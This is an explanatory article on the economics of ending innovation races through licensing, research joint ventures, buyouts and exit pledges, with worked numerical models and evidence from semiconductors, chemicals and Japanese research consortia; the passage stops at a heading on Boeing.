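# Licensing, research joint ventures and buyouts that end innovation races

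## What is an innovation race, and what do rivals gain by ending one?

An innovation race is a contest in which rivals spend on research and the first to succeed takes most of the reward. Patents create many of these races, because a patent's owner can exclude everyone else, including a rival who independently reached the same invention a month later. Being first can also bring rewards without a patent, through secrecy, an early hold on customers or scientific credit. Close finishes are fairly common. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, significant new technologies have often had several inventors at nearly the same time.

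The winner's share of the reward varies from race to race. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, followed structural biologists competing to publish first and found that winners received more attention, but losing teams were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. A race to patent the only practical way of making a product is much closer to winner-take-all, which is the case economists usually model.

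Rivals in an innovation race sometimes make a race-ending agreement, which is any deal after which at least one of them stops its separate research towards the goal. Sometimes one of them simply promises to stop.

### Licence, joint research, purchase, exit

Under a licence, the owner of a technology lets another firm use it, usually for a fee. The licence ends a race if the licensee then gives up its own research. An ex ante licence comes before the licensee has done that research, so it can save the licensee the expense. An ex post licence comes after the research is finished and the money has been spent.

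Rivals form a research joint venture when they share the costs, decisions or results of research while remaining separate firms. They may close one laboratory or run both under a common plan, and they may still compete to sell what the research produces.

A purchase puts both projects under one owner, who can continue both, merge them or drop one. Economists call the purchase a killer acquisition when the buyer intends to shut down the competing project.

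A firm can also end a race by dropping out and leaving the market to its rival. The rival may pay it to do so, as when a patent owner settles a lawsuit by paying the challenger to stay off the market for a time. Or a firm may make an exit pledge, a public promise to leave the race if a stated condition is met. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made such a pledge in its 2018 charter. It promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start assisting it if that rival came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. Artificial general intelligence is, roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

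These categories can overlap. A licence can include a promise to do no further research, and a purchase can begin as a joint venture. Who gains depends less on the legal form than on how many projects continue afterwards and who decides how much effort to put into them.

### The standard model

The usual starting point is Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979). Each firm in his model pays for a laboratory, and a bigger laboratory has a higher success rate, which is the chance per year of making the discovery. The rate stays constant until one firm succeeds and takes the whole prize. Rates add up across firms, so if one firm has a rate of 0.5 a year and its rival 0.25, the first success comes after 1/0.75 years on average, or 16 months, and the faster firm has a two-thirds chance of making it. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) points out that with patient firms this is strategically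 the same as a Tullock contest, which works much like a raffle in that a contestant's chance of winning is its share of the total effort.

Loury assumes that each firm pays for its laboratory once, at the start. Lee and Wilde's reply, *Market Structure and Innovation* (1980), instead has firms pay as they go and stop when any firm succeeds. This change reverses one of Loury's results. When firms pay the full cost at the start, an extra rival lowers each firm's chance of recovering it, so each builds a smaller laboratory. The first discovery still comes sooner because there are more laboratories. With running costs, a fast rival also shortens how long a firm expects to keep paying, and each firm responds to more competition by working harder.

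In both versions, racing firms do more research than would suit them as a group. In *Innovation*, a survey of the field, Bryan and Williams explain that this happens because inventors ignore how their own research lowers the expected return of others trying to invent the same thing. Loury adds that too many firms may enter the race. If research is inefficient below a certain scale, firms keep entering until expected profit falls to zero.

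The excess takes two forms, the first of which is duplicated work. Several laboratories pay towards a discovery that needs to happen only once, and in Loury's model the loser gets nothing for what it spends. Rivals may even run the same experiments. Bryan and Williams report an argument by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin that competing firms choose research programmes that are too similar, because neither firm considers how the other would benefit if their programmes differed more.

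The other is excessive haste. Suppose a firm can bring its discovery forward from June to the start of May, and its rival would have succeeded in the middle of May. The speed-up wins the firm the whole prize, but the two firms together gain only from having the prize two weeks earlier. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Distributional Competition*, shows that this result holds without the steady success rates assumed in older models. In his model, each firm can choose any probability distribution of discovery dates, at a cost that rises in a regular way with speed. By any given date, a racing firm is at least as likely to have succeeded as it would be if a single planner chose the distribution for all the firms. The planner counts only the prize and the research costs, however, so "excessive" here means excessive for the firms. Loury's welfare comparison likewise sets aside any difference between what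 an invention earns and what it is worth to everyone else.

### An illustrative race between two firms

Let the prize be 1 and the discount rate 10% a year, and let a success rate of x a year cost x²/2 a year, so that speed gets steadily more expensive. Costs run until someone succeeds, as in Lee and Wilde. If the rival's rate is y, a firm's position in the race is worth

(x − x²/2) / (x + y + 0.1).

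The numerator is what the firm expects to collect in a year minus what it spends. Dividing by the denominator converts that yearly amount into a present value. The denominator is larger when the race is likely to end soon or when the firm discounts the future more heavily.

Each firm raises x until the cost of a little more speed equals the expected gain. At rate x, one more unit of speed costs x. Success brings the firm the prize of 1, less the value of the position in the race that it gives up by ending it. When both firms choose their rates this way, each settles at x = 0.696, and its position is worth 1 − 0.696 = 0.304. At that rate, a firm has about an even chance of success within a year.

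A joint owner running both projects under one plan is in less of a hurry than a racing firm, because it gives up two positions when the search ends instead of one. It sets each project at x = 0.270, and the two together are worth 0.730. A racing firm ignores the 0.304 that its rival loses when the firm wins.

| | Success rate of each project | Worth to the firms together | Average wait | Research spending, present value |
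|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms racing | 0.696 | 0.608 | 0.72 years | 0.325 |
| Both projects under one plan | 0.270 | 0.730 | 1.85 years | 0.114 |
| One project, the rival gone | 0.358 | 0.642 | 2.79 years | 0.140 |

Under the joint plan, the firms are 20% better off and everyone else waits more than two and a half times as long for the innovation. The firms lose about 0.09 of the discounted prize to the delay but save 0.21 in research spending. All of that saving comes from doing the research more slowly. The joint owner keeps both laboratories open because, in this example, they do not repeat each other's experiments. If partners could also pool their results, they would gain more than the table shows, and the wait might be shorter.

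The last row of the table covers a rival that leaves, or a buyer that shuts down the project it has bought. The firms' joint gain shrinks to about 5%, because costs rise steeply when one laboratory does all the work. Reaching a given success rate with one project costs twice as much as splitting it between two. Shutting a project down would be more attractive if each laboratory had a large fixed cost, or if both were pursuing the same approach. Without a payment, the firm that leaves loses 0.304 while the firm that stays gains 0.338, so it would be odd for a profit-seeking firm to pledge to leave for nothing.

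A party's outside option is what it expects to get if no deal is made and the race goes on. Here it is 0.304 for each firm, so any split of the 0.730 that gives each firm more than 0.304 is better for both than racing. The prospect of such a bargain can cause waste. Bryan and Williams cite work by Joshua Gans and Scott Stern on firms that build research capacity they never expect to use, because the threat of inventing a substitute gets them better terms on a licence.

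This model assumes that no firm is ever ahead, a simplification that is important in later cases. A firm that has searched for five years is no closer to success than one that started today. In real races, one firm (the leader) is often closer to success than its rival (the laggard). *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces a line of models going back to 1983 in which firms watch each other's progress and laggards may leapfrog the leader or become discouraged. A discouraged laggard has a poor outside option and should accept a low price, but the leader then has less reason to buy it out.

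### When the delay hurts other people

The joint plan is the best possible one if the prize equals the invention's full value. The prize is usually smaller, because buyers typically value a new product at more than they pay for it, and later inventors build on it without paying.

Whether society gains from ending the race in this example depends on S, the invention's total value to society, including the 1 that goes to the winner. If the public also discounts the future at 10%, the joint plan is better for society than the race only if S is below about 2.4, and keeping only one project is better than the race only if S is below about 1.2. Once S passes about 5.5, even the race is too slow, because the firms' haste only partly makes up for their ignoring benefits they cannot collect.

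Most evidence puts S above these thresholds for inventions in general. William Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured about 2.2 percent of the total surplus from innovation in American nonfarm business since the Second World War, a figure reported in NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* Taken literally, that makes S about 45. Bryan and Williams cite other work that finds social returns to research at least twice as high as private returns, and they judge the gap to be large even after allowing for the waste in races. A gap in rates of return does not translate directly into a value of S, and an average over the whole economy is weak evidence about any one race. Still, the presumption should be that the public loses more from a slower race than the firms save.

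Bryan and Williams describe one exception. A heart drug only slightly better than those already on sale might capture nearly the whole market while improving patients' health only slightly. Its maker would profit mostly by taking sales from other firms, so S may be below 1, and the public would lose little if the drug arrived late.

Besides saving on research costs, the firms may also want to stop racing so that they can avoid competing with each other. Bryan and Williams note that joint profits are often higher after a licence because the two firms can then act as a monopoly. That part of the gain comes from the higher prices the public pays, and any delay harms the public further.

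### When the delay helps

Rushing can lower the quality of research, and other people may have to fix it. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured this with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of three-dimensional protein structures with objective measures of each one's quality. The most scientifically promising structures drew the most competition, and scientists finished them faster but at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first, which suggests that the race caused it rather than some difficulty specific to the important proteins. They estimate the cost of improving the low-quality structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

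If haste causes accidents that harm outsiders, even a small amount of harm can make the slower joint plan better for society than the race. When S = 3 in the example, the race is better by only 0.057, or about 2% of the invention's value. Any extra harm from racing above that amount, in present value, makes the joint plan better. The firms would have chosen the joint plan anyway to save money, but nothing ensures that the pace they choose is slow enough to be safe.

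If the danger is large enough, the firms themselves may want to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms whose advancing technology may set off a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Each step forward raises a firm's profit and lowers its rival's. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, and each knows the other is rational, they stop, but no earlier than a monopolist would and possibly much later. The latest they might stop is the point at which a firm would stop if it always wrongly believed that its rival was about to, and so kept expecting to profit from one more step. If each firm learns slowly enough that the other has stopped, they may also race until disaster strikes.

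Whether a delay reduces the danger depends on where the danger comes from. In *Racing to Ruin*, it comes from advancing, so stopping removes it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), it comes from the gap between the most advanced technology and a safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, which moves forward at its own fixed speed. A pause then helps because safety catches up, though the firms remain exposed until it does. The firms race when the risk is low and hold back without any agreement when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can sustain itself, and an understanding between rivals could make the most difference there. Both models count disaster only as lost profit. A firm that ignores the harm to others will race in some cases where the public would want it to slow down, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint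 would be easier to sustain if firms took social losses into account.

Antitrust law applies to these deals because they are agreements between competitors to compete less, and they may delay inventions and raise prices for customers who had no say in them. It does not forbid them all, since some avoid duplicated work or combine skills that neither firm has alone.

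## How can licensing a lead persuade a rival to stop its own research?

An established firm can profit from sharing a better production method that it would usually keep from competitors. Gallini (1984), in *Deterrence by market sharing*, described this happening when a rival is about to start its own research. If the established firm licenses its current technology, the rival can produce cheaply straight away and has less to gain from research. The established firm gives up part of its market, but it would probably have lost that part anyway, and it earns money from the license.

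Gallini treats research as a search in which a firm pays for each attempt without knowing how good the result will be. The rival keeps searching as long as the improvement it expects is worth more than the next attempt costs. A licence gives the rival a better technology to start from, so fewer results would count as improvements and it may stop searching. If it stops, the established firm avoids the risk that its rival will find a better method.

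### An illustrative licence

Suppose two firms sell the same product, each chooses how much to make, and the price is 100 minus their total output. The leader makes a unit for 20 and the rival for 50. The rival can spend 400 on research to lower its own cost to 20, using a method that the leader's patent does not cover.

In this market, a firm with unit cost c facing a competitor with unit cost d produces

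(100 − 2c + d) / 3

and its profit is the square of that number. If the rival stays at 50, it earns 44 and the leader earns 1,344. If the rival does the research, each firm earns 711, and the rival has 311 left after paying for it. It therefore does the research.

If the leader offers a licence at a royalty of r per unit, the rival's cost becomes 20 + r and its profit is ((80 − 2r)/3)². The leader can raise r to about 13.5, where this profit falls to 311. At any lower royalty, the rival prefers the licence to its own research.

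| | Rival's profit after research or fee | Leader's profit | Price to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence, rival does no research | 44 | 1,344 | 56.7 |
| No licence, rival does the research | 311 | 711 | 46.7 |
| Licence for a fixed fee of 400 | 311 | 1,111 | 46.7 |
| Licence at a royalty of 13.5 a unit | 311 | 1,211 | 51.2 |

The leader would prefer the first row, but without a licence the rival would do its own research. Compared with that outcome, the royalty earns the leader an extra 500, of which 400 is saved research costs and 100 comes from weaker competition. Buyers lose about 231 through the higher price and smaller output. Society still gains about 269 overall, but only because the research in this example would have duplicated an existing method. If the research might have led to a better method, stopping it could easily lose society more than it saved.

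The licence needs no clause forbidding research, since the rival has no reason to do any, but the leader could earn more with such a clause. At a royalty of 40 the rival would sell nothing, so the licence would in effect be a payment to stay out of the market. The leader would earn the full monopoly profit of 1,600 and could pay the rival 311 and keep 1,289. Without a binding promise, the rival would take the money and do the research anyway.

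### Fixed fees and royalties

A fixed fee does not change what an extra unit costs the licensee to make, so both firms in the example compete as hard as they would have after the research, and buyers pay the same price. A royalty makes each extra unit more expensive for the licensee, so it sells less and leaves more of the market to the leader. The leader therefore prefers the royalty, but buyers are better off with the fee.

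Royalties are harder to enforce than upfront fees because the owner has to know how much the licensee produces. Mukherjee and Mukherjee (2002), in *Licensing and the Incentive for Innovation*, also point out that a licensee may learn to imitate the technology or invent around it. It can then stop paying royalties, but the owner will already have collected any upfront fee. According to de Bettignies, Gainullin and colleagues (2018), in *The Effects of Downstream Competition on Upstream Innovation and Licensing*, contracts in the chemical industry usually include fixed fees, and the customary royalty, where there is one, is around 2%. The royalty in the example is 26% of the price, but if the rival's research cost 50 instead of 400, the leader could charge only about 1.4 a unit, or 3% of the price.

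*On the Licensing of Innovations* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) finds that when two equally efficient producers can license for a fixed fee, they tend to license minor innovations but not major ones. The same market shows why, if the rival cannot do research. With a licence, both firms produce at a cost of 20 and together earn 1,422. Without one, they earn 1,389 if the rival's cost is 50, so a licence creates a small gain to share. Once the rival's cost is above 52, they earn more without a licence, because the leader has most of the market to itself. At 60, the rival cannot sell at all and the leader earns 1,600, so no fee could make both firms better off.

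The threat of research can reverse this result. If the rival at 60 can also reach 20 by spending 400, the leader can expect only 711 without a licence, and a licence fee of 400 suits both firms. The leader would then share a large advantage only with a rival that could otherwise catch up.

### When the option to license encourages research

The option to license can encourage research as well as discourage it, as Gallini and Winter (1985) showed in *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation*. They distinguish licensing ex post, to replace an inefficient way of producing, from licensing ex ante, to avoid wasteful research. In their model of two firms, licensing discourages research when the firms' initial costs are far apart and encourages it when they are close.

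In the example above, the firms' unit costs are far apart. Suppose instead that both start at 50 and earn 278 each, and that the research needed to reach 20 now costs 1,150. A firm that gets there alone earns 1,344, a gain of 1,067, which is too little to pay for the research. But it could then license the method to the other firm at a royalty of just under 30 per unit. The other firm would accept, since its unit cost including the royalty would be slightly below 50, and the innovator would collect almost 200 more. This raises the gain to about 1,267, which makes the research worth doing. The firms had no reason to license at the start, because neither had anything the other needed.

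Mukherjee and Mukherjee reach a similar result by varying the cost of research. When research is cheap enough for both firms to do, one of them can choose to leave it to the other because it expects to get a licence. Licence income can also make research worthwhile when it is too expensive for either firm to do for its own use. They find that licensing never lowers total welfare, but they assume a fixed fee and research that always succeeds. The welfare finding therefore leaves out the higher prices that royalties cause and the possibility that a second project would have found something better.

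The division of the gains also affects how much research firms do. In their 1985 paper, Katz and Shapiro note that licensing may lower the return to innovation if the licensee captures most of the benefit. *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation* (1987), also by Katz and Shapiro, models a race in which the loser can benefit from the discovery afterwards. In that model, industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but they develop major ones only if imitation is difficult. A firm that expects to license the discovery cheaply or copy it easily loses less by coming second than it would in the standard race, so it may prefer to let its rival do the research.

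New firms may do research in the hope of licensing the result to an established one. Gans and Stern (2000), in *Incumbency and R&D Incentives*, start from the fact that a monopoly usually earns more than two competitors do together (1,600 against 1,422 in the example). A successful newcomer can therefore agree to sell or license its invention to the established firm instead of competing with it. An exclusive licence works much like a purchase. The established firm's own laboratory still helps it bargain over the price, but when it expects the fee to be low enough, it treats the newcomer's research as a replacement for its own and does less as the newcomer does more.

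This depends on the two firms earning less in total as competitors than a monopoly would. *How Entrepreneurs Affect the Rate and Direction of Inventive Activity* identifies that assumption as the reason newcomers never enter the market in Gans and Stern's model. If the new product is different enough to bring in new customers, total profits may rise after entry, and there may be no licensing deal that benefits both firms.

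### Helping a future competitor

Owners often worry that a licensee will become a stronger competitor. *The Licensing Dilemma* (Fosfuri, 2006) retells how the American electronics company RCA licensed its colour television technology to several Japanese companies for use only in Japan. They quickly mastered it and began competing with RCA in the United States. Limits on territory or output can reduce this danger while they are in force, but the licensee keeps what it has learned.

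The bargain in the first example can also fail if the rival learns from the license. Suppose working with the leader's method teaches the rival enough to cut the cost of its own research from 400 to 100. The rival would then do the research and stop paying the royalty of 13.5. To prevent this, the leader would have to charge no more than about 2.9. Some owners instead use a grant-back clause, which requires licensees to hand over any improvements they make. The clause protects the owner from falling behind, but it also gives licensees less reason to improve anything, so competition authorities watch it.

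The risk is greater if the leader has not finished its own research. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, model a two-stage race in which the leader does more research than the follower and both work harder if the follower catches up. A licence to the leader's intermediate results lets the follower catch up, so it may intensify the race unless the follower also agrees to stop or coordinate its work. Some licences are meant to keep a contest going. Lee and Jindapon (2024), in *Bargaining over R&D Technology in Open Innovation*, consider a firm that licenses an advanced research technology to its competitors, for a fixed fee and a contingent fee, before they all compete for the same prize. They find that at least some firms always reach such an agreement.

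A leader that must face competition sooner or later can try to choose its competitor. In Rockett's *Choosing the Competition and Patent Licensing* (1990), a patent owner expects two firms to consider entering when its patent expires, and it licenses the weaker one early to keep the stronger one out. Suppose that, in the same market, the patent owner and a strong entrant both have a unit cost of 20, and the entrant must spend 650 on a plant. Against the patent owner alone, the entrant would earn 711 before the cost of the plant, so it would enter. If a weak licensee with a unit cost of 40 is already selling, the strong firm would earn only 625, so it stays out. The patent owner then earns 1,111 instead of 711. Rockett also presents cases in which keeping out a stronger rival seems to have been an important motive for licensing.

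A firm may even profit from helping weak competitors for free. Hollis (1996), in *Subsidizing the Competition*, argues that many small entrants may threaten an established firm less than a few large ones, because each sells too little to gain experience and lower its costs. He sees an example in IBM, which published the complete technical specifications of its personal computer when it entered the market in the early 1980s. The many firms that copied the machine also took business from IBM's established rivals, such as Apple and Commodore. Hollis notes that IBM initially captured 80% of the corporate market, and that the copiers at first competed more successfully with each other than with IBM. The same theory might explain why many American licences in a 1983 survey he cites had royalties as low as 0.1% of sales. Low royalties could also mean that the licensee had a good alternative or had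 already paid a fixed fee.

### Several owners competing to license

A leader can hold out for a high royalty only if the rival cannot get similar technology elsewhere. Arora and Fosfuri (1999), in *Licensing the Market for Technology*, asked what happens when several firms own technologies that can replace one another. Let π(N) be the profit of each firm when N firms are selling. An owner that licenses one more firm and collects all of its profit gains

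2π(N + 1) − π(N).

In the illustrative market, where every firm has a unit cost of 20, a single seller earns 1,600 and each of two sellers earns 711. A monopolist that licensed an outsider would therefore lose 178, even if it collected all of the licensee's profit. With three sellers, each earns 400. If there are already two owners, one of them can gain 89 by licensing an outsider, because its own profit and the licensee's total 800 instead of 711. The other owner's profit falls from 711 to 400, so it does better by licensing someone too. There are then four sellers, and each owner collects 512. Both owners would have earned more if neither had licensed, but neither can prevent this outcome alone.

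This competition lets a rival that is deciding whether to do its own research license from whichever owner charges less. The rival then has less reason to do the research, but the owners earn less from supplying it. Arora and Fosfuri point out that owners would gain by agreeing among themselves to license less. Stronger patents may even reduce owners' profits, because they make licences easier to write and so encourage more licensing. Lower profits from owning a technology also weaken the incentive to develop one.

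### Evidence from chemicals and semiconductors

Fosfuri tested the part of this theory about competing owners with data on licensing by large chemical firms between 1986 and 1996, covering 107 products. Licensing rose with the number of potential technology suppliers up to a point, then declined. Firms also licensed less when they had a larger share of the product market, as one would expect if large producers have more sales to lose.

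His account of ethylene glycol, an ingredient of antifreeze, shows how an outsider can force producers to license more. Union Carbide, the largest producer, kept its process to itself. Scientific Design, an engineering firm that did not make the product, licensed a competing process to anyone who would pay. As a result, Shell and eventually Union Carbide licensed more. In acrylic acid, by contrast, eventually all the potential licensors were producers with similar stakes, and they grew cautious about licensing.

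These results are only indirect evidence for Gallini's argument. Fosfuri measured how often firms licensed and explicitly set aside licences meant to block entry. He did not measure whether licensees gave up research they would otherwise have done.

De Bettignies and colleagues studied inventors that don't sell the product themselves but can license one or both of two competing producers. They used data on listed American firms from 1976 to 2006 and treated cuts in import tariffs as increases in competition. Stronger competition made licensing only one producer more attractive, because a sole licensee can use its lower costs to take customers from the other. The producer left out may then have more reason to look for its own technology, so a licence can end one firm's research while encouraging another's.

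The closest evidence on races comes from semiconductors, where a single product may need patents belonging to many firms. Each firm tries to collect more patents than its rivals to strengthen its bargaining position. *Jostling for Advantage or Not* (Siebert and von Graevenitz, 2009) reports that most licences in the industry between 1989 and 1999 were ex ante. In its theory, firms agree early when they compete closely in selling products, because ending up with fewer patents would then be especially damaging. Firms can wait when most of the patents block one another, because even the winner needs the loser's permission and so gains less from winning. Annual data from those years supported both predictions, with controls for firm size, patent holdings and the cost of making deals. Under these licences, firms promised not to sue each other over patents in a given field. They did not exchange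 know-how or coordinate their research, and each kept its own laboratories running, so at most the licences made the race less intense.

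## Do research joint ventures replace a race or slow it down?

The semiconductor licences left every firm's laboratory running, but a research joint venture can slow the research itself. In the illustrative race between two firms, putting both projects under one plan cut each project's success rate by more than half. But many joint ventures work on production methods that every member can use, so no firm wins outright, and the members would learn from each other's work even without an agreement. Cooperation can speed research up under these conditions.

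### Two firms and a spillover

The usual model comes from *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988). Two firms sell the same product at a price of a − bQ, where Q is their total output, and each starts with a unit cost of c. A firm that does an amount x of research lowers its own unit cost by x and its rival's by βx. The spillover, β, is the share of the cost reduction that the rival gets without paying. The research costs γx²/2, so each further reduction is more expensive than the last. After the research, the firms compete by choosing how much to produce.

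Each firm works out in advance how research will affect this competition. As in the licensing examples, a firm produces more when its own cost falls and less when its rival's cost falls, and its own cost has twice the effect. One unit of research by the rival lowers the firm's own cost by β and the rival's by 1, so it changes the firm's output by

(2β − 1) / 3b.

The rival's research therefore hurts the firm if β is below 1/2 and helps it if β is above 1/2. A firm choosing its research alone ignores this effect on the other. Each firm then does

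x* = (a − c)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

If the firms choose their research together to maximise their joint profit, but still compete to sell the product, each does

x̂ = (a − c)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²].

The second formula has 1 + β where the first has 2 − β. The term 2 − β measures how a firm's research affects its own output, and adding its effect on the rival's output, 2β − 1, gives 1 + β. Joint decisions therefore raise research only when β exceeds 1/2.

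As an illustration, let a = 160, c = 60, b = 1 and γ = 2.

| Spillover β | Who decides on research | Research by each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Each firm alone | 26.3 | 72.3 | 1,231 |
| 0.2 | Both together | 15.9 | 80.6 | 1,323 |
| 0.8 | Each firm alone | 17.5 | 72.3 | 1,616 |
| 0.8 | Both together | 31.25 | 55.8 | 1,736 |

The firms earn more by deciding together in both cases, so their wish to cooperate isn't evidence that cooperation will speed up research. When β is 0.2, the firms gain 183 in total and buyers lose about 698. When β is 0.8, the firms gain about 240 and buyers gain about 1,578.

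In a correction to their paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) write that the spillover β is usually larger for basic research than for the development of a particular product. It is also larger when firms make a standardised product, because results are then easier to copy. β depends on the agreement too, since partners with a single integrated laboratory may share everything, which makes β equal to 1.

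The model leaves out duplicated research, which many rivals cooperate to avoid. In the model, one firm's cost reductions always add to the other's, as if the two laboratories never made the same discovery. If they often did, partners could do less research without making less progress, and a venture with a low β might do less harm than the table suggests. Partners short of money could also spend the savings on approaches that neither could afford before.

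### Sharing results but not budgets

The firms in the table coordinate their budgets without sharing more of their results. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, treat coordinating budgets and sharing results as separate choices. They find that if firms share their results but each still sets its own budget, technology improves less and prices are higher than if the firms had worked independently. A venture that shares results and also decides on research jointly produces the largest total gain for firms and buyers when firms compete on quantity, and in most cases when they compete on price.

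With the same numbers, sharing alone can lead to higher costs and prices. Suppose that β would be 0.2 without an agreement, and the firms agree to share everything but keep separate budgets. Each cuts its research from 26.3 to 14.3, because any cost reduction it pays for helps its rival just as much. Unit costs then fall by 28.6, instead of 31.6 without the agreement, and the price rises from 72.3 to 74.3. The firms still prefer the agreement, because spending less on research raises each firm's earnings from 1,231 to 1,633.

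If they also set their budgets together, each does 30 units of research and the price falls to 53.3. Research is so cheap in this example that unit costs reach zero, which no real venture could expect. But the ranking matches a general result that *Competing Research Joint Ventures* (Kamien and Zang, 1993) starts from, which is that full sharing with joint budgets gives lower prices and higher profits than sharing alone, joint budgets alone or no cooperation. The paper then shows that splitting the industry into exactly two competing ventures can lower prices further than putting every firm in one.

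### Competition after the research

Katz (1986), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, considers firms that agree, before starting research, to share its costs and results. Sharing costs encourages research because each member pays for only part of its own work, but sharing results discourages it because that work also helps the other members.

The second effect is stronger when members compete closely. Suppose two firms sell identical products and compete only on price. If both get the same cost-saving method, competition pushes the price down to their new cost and neither profits from the improvement. A firm that expected this would not pay for the research. If the two firms sold in unrelated markets, each could use the method without hurting the other, and sharing would make the research more efficient.

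Katz finds that industry-wide research agreements tend to benefit society when competition between the products is weak, results already spill over between firms, extensive sharing is technically possible and the research is basic. By contrast, an agreement between firms to license their results to each other without royalties lowers innovation, however many firms take part.

Members can also use the cost-sharing rule to hold research back. Course notes on the paper, *Katz (1986)* (2016), explain that a firm's share of the cost of its own project can exceed 100%. The extra charge works like a tax on research, and firms might agree to it if each one's discoveries mainly took sales from the others. The notes add that a venture is unlikely to slow innovation if its members can still do their own research. A clause that bars them from doing so is therefore more worrying than the joint laboratory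 itself.

Firms often keep their own laboratories when they join a research venture. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models two firms that choose how much joint and separate research to do. Joint research makes up between 20% and 80% of the total, with a larger share when spillovers are larger, so the venture replaces part of the race. The paper also finds that the two kinds of research reinforce each other, because what firms learn together helps their separate work, so the venture may intensify the rest of the race.

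### Sematech and the Japanese consortia

Fourteen leading American semiconductor producers formed Sematech in 1987 because they were losing market share. The government contributed $100 million a year. The consortium worked on manufacturing technology, and its members kept competing to sell chips.

*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) compares members of the Sematech consortium with other American semiconductor firms to see how membership affected research spending, profits, investment and productivity. Irwin and Klenow reasoned that members' research spending should rise if Sematech committed them to research that helps the whole industry and that no firm would pay for alone, and fall if it let them share work that each had been doing separately. The 1994 version of the paper, *High Tech R&D Subsidies*, notes that a commitment to industry-wide research would be a reason for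 the government subsidy.

Irwin and Klenow found that Sematech members' research spending fell relative to sales. According to the National Academies' *Securing the Future* (2003), which reviews their study, the data covered 1971 to 1993 and the drop was small and only marginally significant. Irwin and Klenow concluded that Sematech had mainly reduced duplication. That is plausible, but spending measures research input, not output. Members might also have spent less because each could rely on the others' results, as in the example of sharing without joint budgets. With only 14 members, all large firms that chose to join, it is hard to separate the consortium's effect from other changes affecting large chipmakers at the time.

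American chipmakers regained some market share after 1987, and supporters credited Sematech. Irwin and Klenow attribute the recovery more to a falling dollar, trade agreements with Japan and the declining importance of memory chips, according to *No Thanks For Sharing*, Reason magazine's report on the study.

Japan offers more cases to compare because its government sponsored many research consortia in different technologies. In *Japanese Research Consortia* (1998), Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara found that firms that took part often spent more on research and got more patents from it, whereas spending fell at Sematech. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2000), they counted firms' patents in each consortium's target technology before, during and after the project. Consortia did better when members had more to learn from each other and when the research was basic. They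 did somewhat worse when members' products competed closely, though this result was weaker.

This pattern fits the theory well, and patents reflect results more closely than spending does. But firms can patent more without inventing more, and officials may have chosen technologies or companies that were already promising. The studies are better evidence about which consortia work than about how much the average one achieves.

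### Do joint ventures help members fix prices?

Partners who meet to discuss research can also discuss prices. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin consider firms that cooperate in both research and production. If spillovers are large, these firms do more research than firms that cooperate only in research, because they keep more of the gains. But they produce less than firms that do not cooperate at all, so buyers may be worse off despite the better technology.

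Since 1984, American firms have been able to register joint research with the antitrust authorities in return for milder treatment, which gives economists a list of ventures to study. In *Collusion through Joint R&D*, Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2010) studied 785 ventures from 1985 to 1999. They could not observe prices or costs, so they looked at market shares. A venture's members should gain customers from outside firms if it lowers their costs, and lose customers to those firms if it helps them raise prices.

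Ventures between firms that did not compete raised members' market shares by 3.4 percentage points over three years. Ventures between competitors had an average effect close to zero. But many firms belonged to several ventures at once. In 1999, the oil company Chevron met 9 of its 31 competitors through joint research, though never more than 5 of them in the same venture. Duso and colleagues counted all the competitors a firm met in any venture as its network. Firms in the largest quarter of networks lost 2.8 percentage points of market share, while small networks had no clear effect. Duso and colleagues estimate that a network becomes a concern once it includes about 18% of a firm's direct competitors.

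Members might also lose market share because a large venture is badly run. Duso and colleagues checked this by looking at networks of firms that did not compete, and found that members of the medium and large ones gained market share. It is harder to rule out that competitors used their ventures to slow research. Their costs would then fall more slowly, and they would lose customers without discussing prices. Duso and colleagues control for each firm's research spending, which makes this less likely, but spending is an imperfect measure of progress. Buyers would pay more whether the firms colluded on prices or slowed their research.

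*Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* (Sovinsky, 2021), the later version of a study by Goeree and Helland, used a change in US antitrust policy to test whether firms also join research ventures to collude. In 1993, the Justice Department made it easier for the first member of a cartel to confess and escape prosecution, and a year later it extended the offer to individuals. This made price fixing riskier but gave firms no new reason to avoid joint research. If firms joined ventures only for the research, the change should have had little effect on how many joined.

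Using data from 1986 to 2001, Sovinsky estimates that the probability of joining a venture fell by 41% among computer and semiconductor makers, 34% among telecommunications firms and 33% among oil refiners. The estimates depend heavily on how she defines the market, ranging from 21% to 90% for computers and semiconductors. She finds no significant effect on research spending or patents, which supports her assumption that the policy did not change the value of research itself. But she warns that her estimates may include some effects of the internet boom, which began in the mid-1990s, and of major changes in telecommunications at the same time.

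Sovinsky also describes a price-fixing case involving memory-chip makers that had belonged to various research ventures. Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty and paid more than $732 million in fines. Micron, a member of Sematech, had also taken part but avoided a fine by confessing. The companies' membership in these ventures does not prove that the price fixing began there.

The two studies have different weaknesses but similar findings, so at least some ventures probably helped competitors collude. The risk seems to come mainly from overlapping ventures that connect much of an industry. A single project between two of many competitors is less concerning.

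### Boeing and the very large airliner

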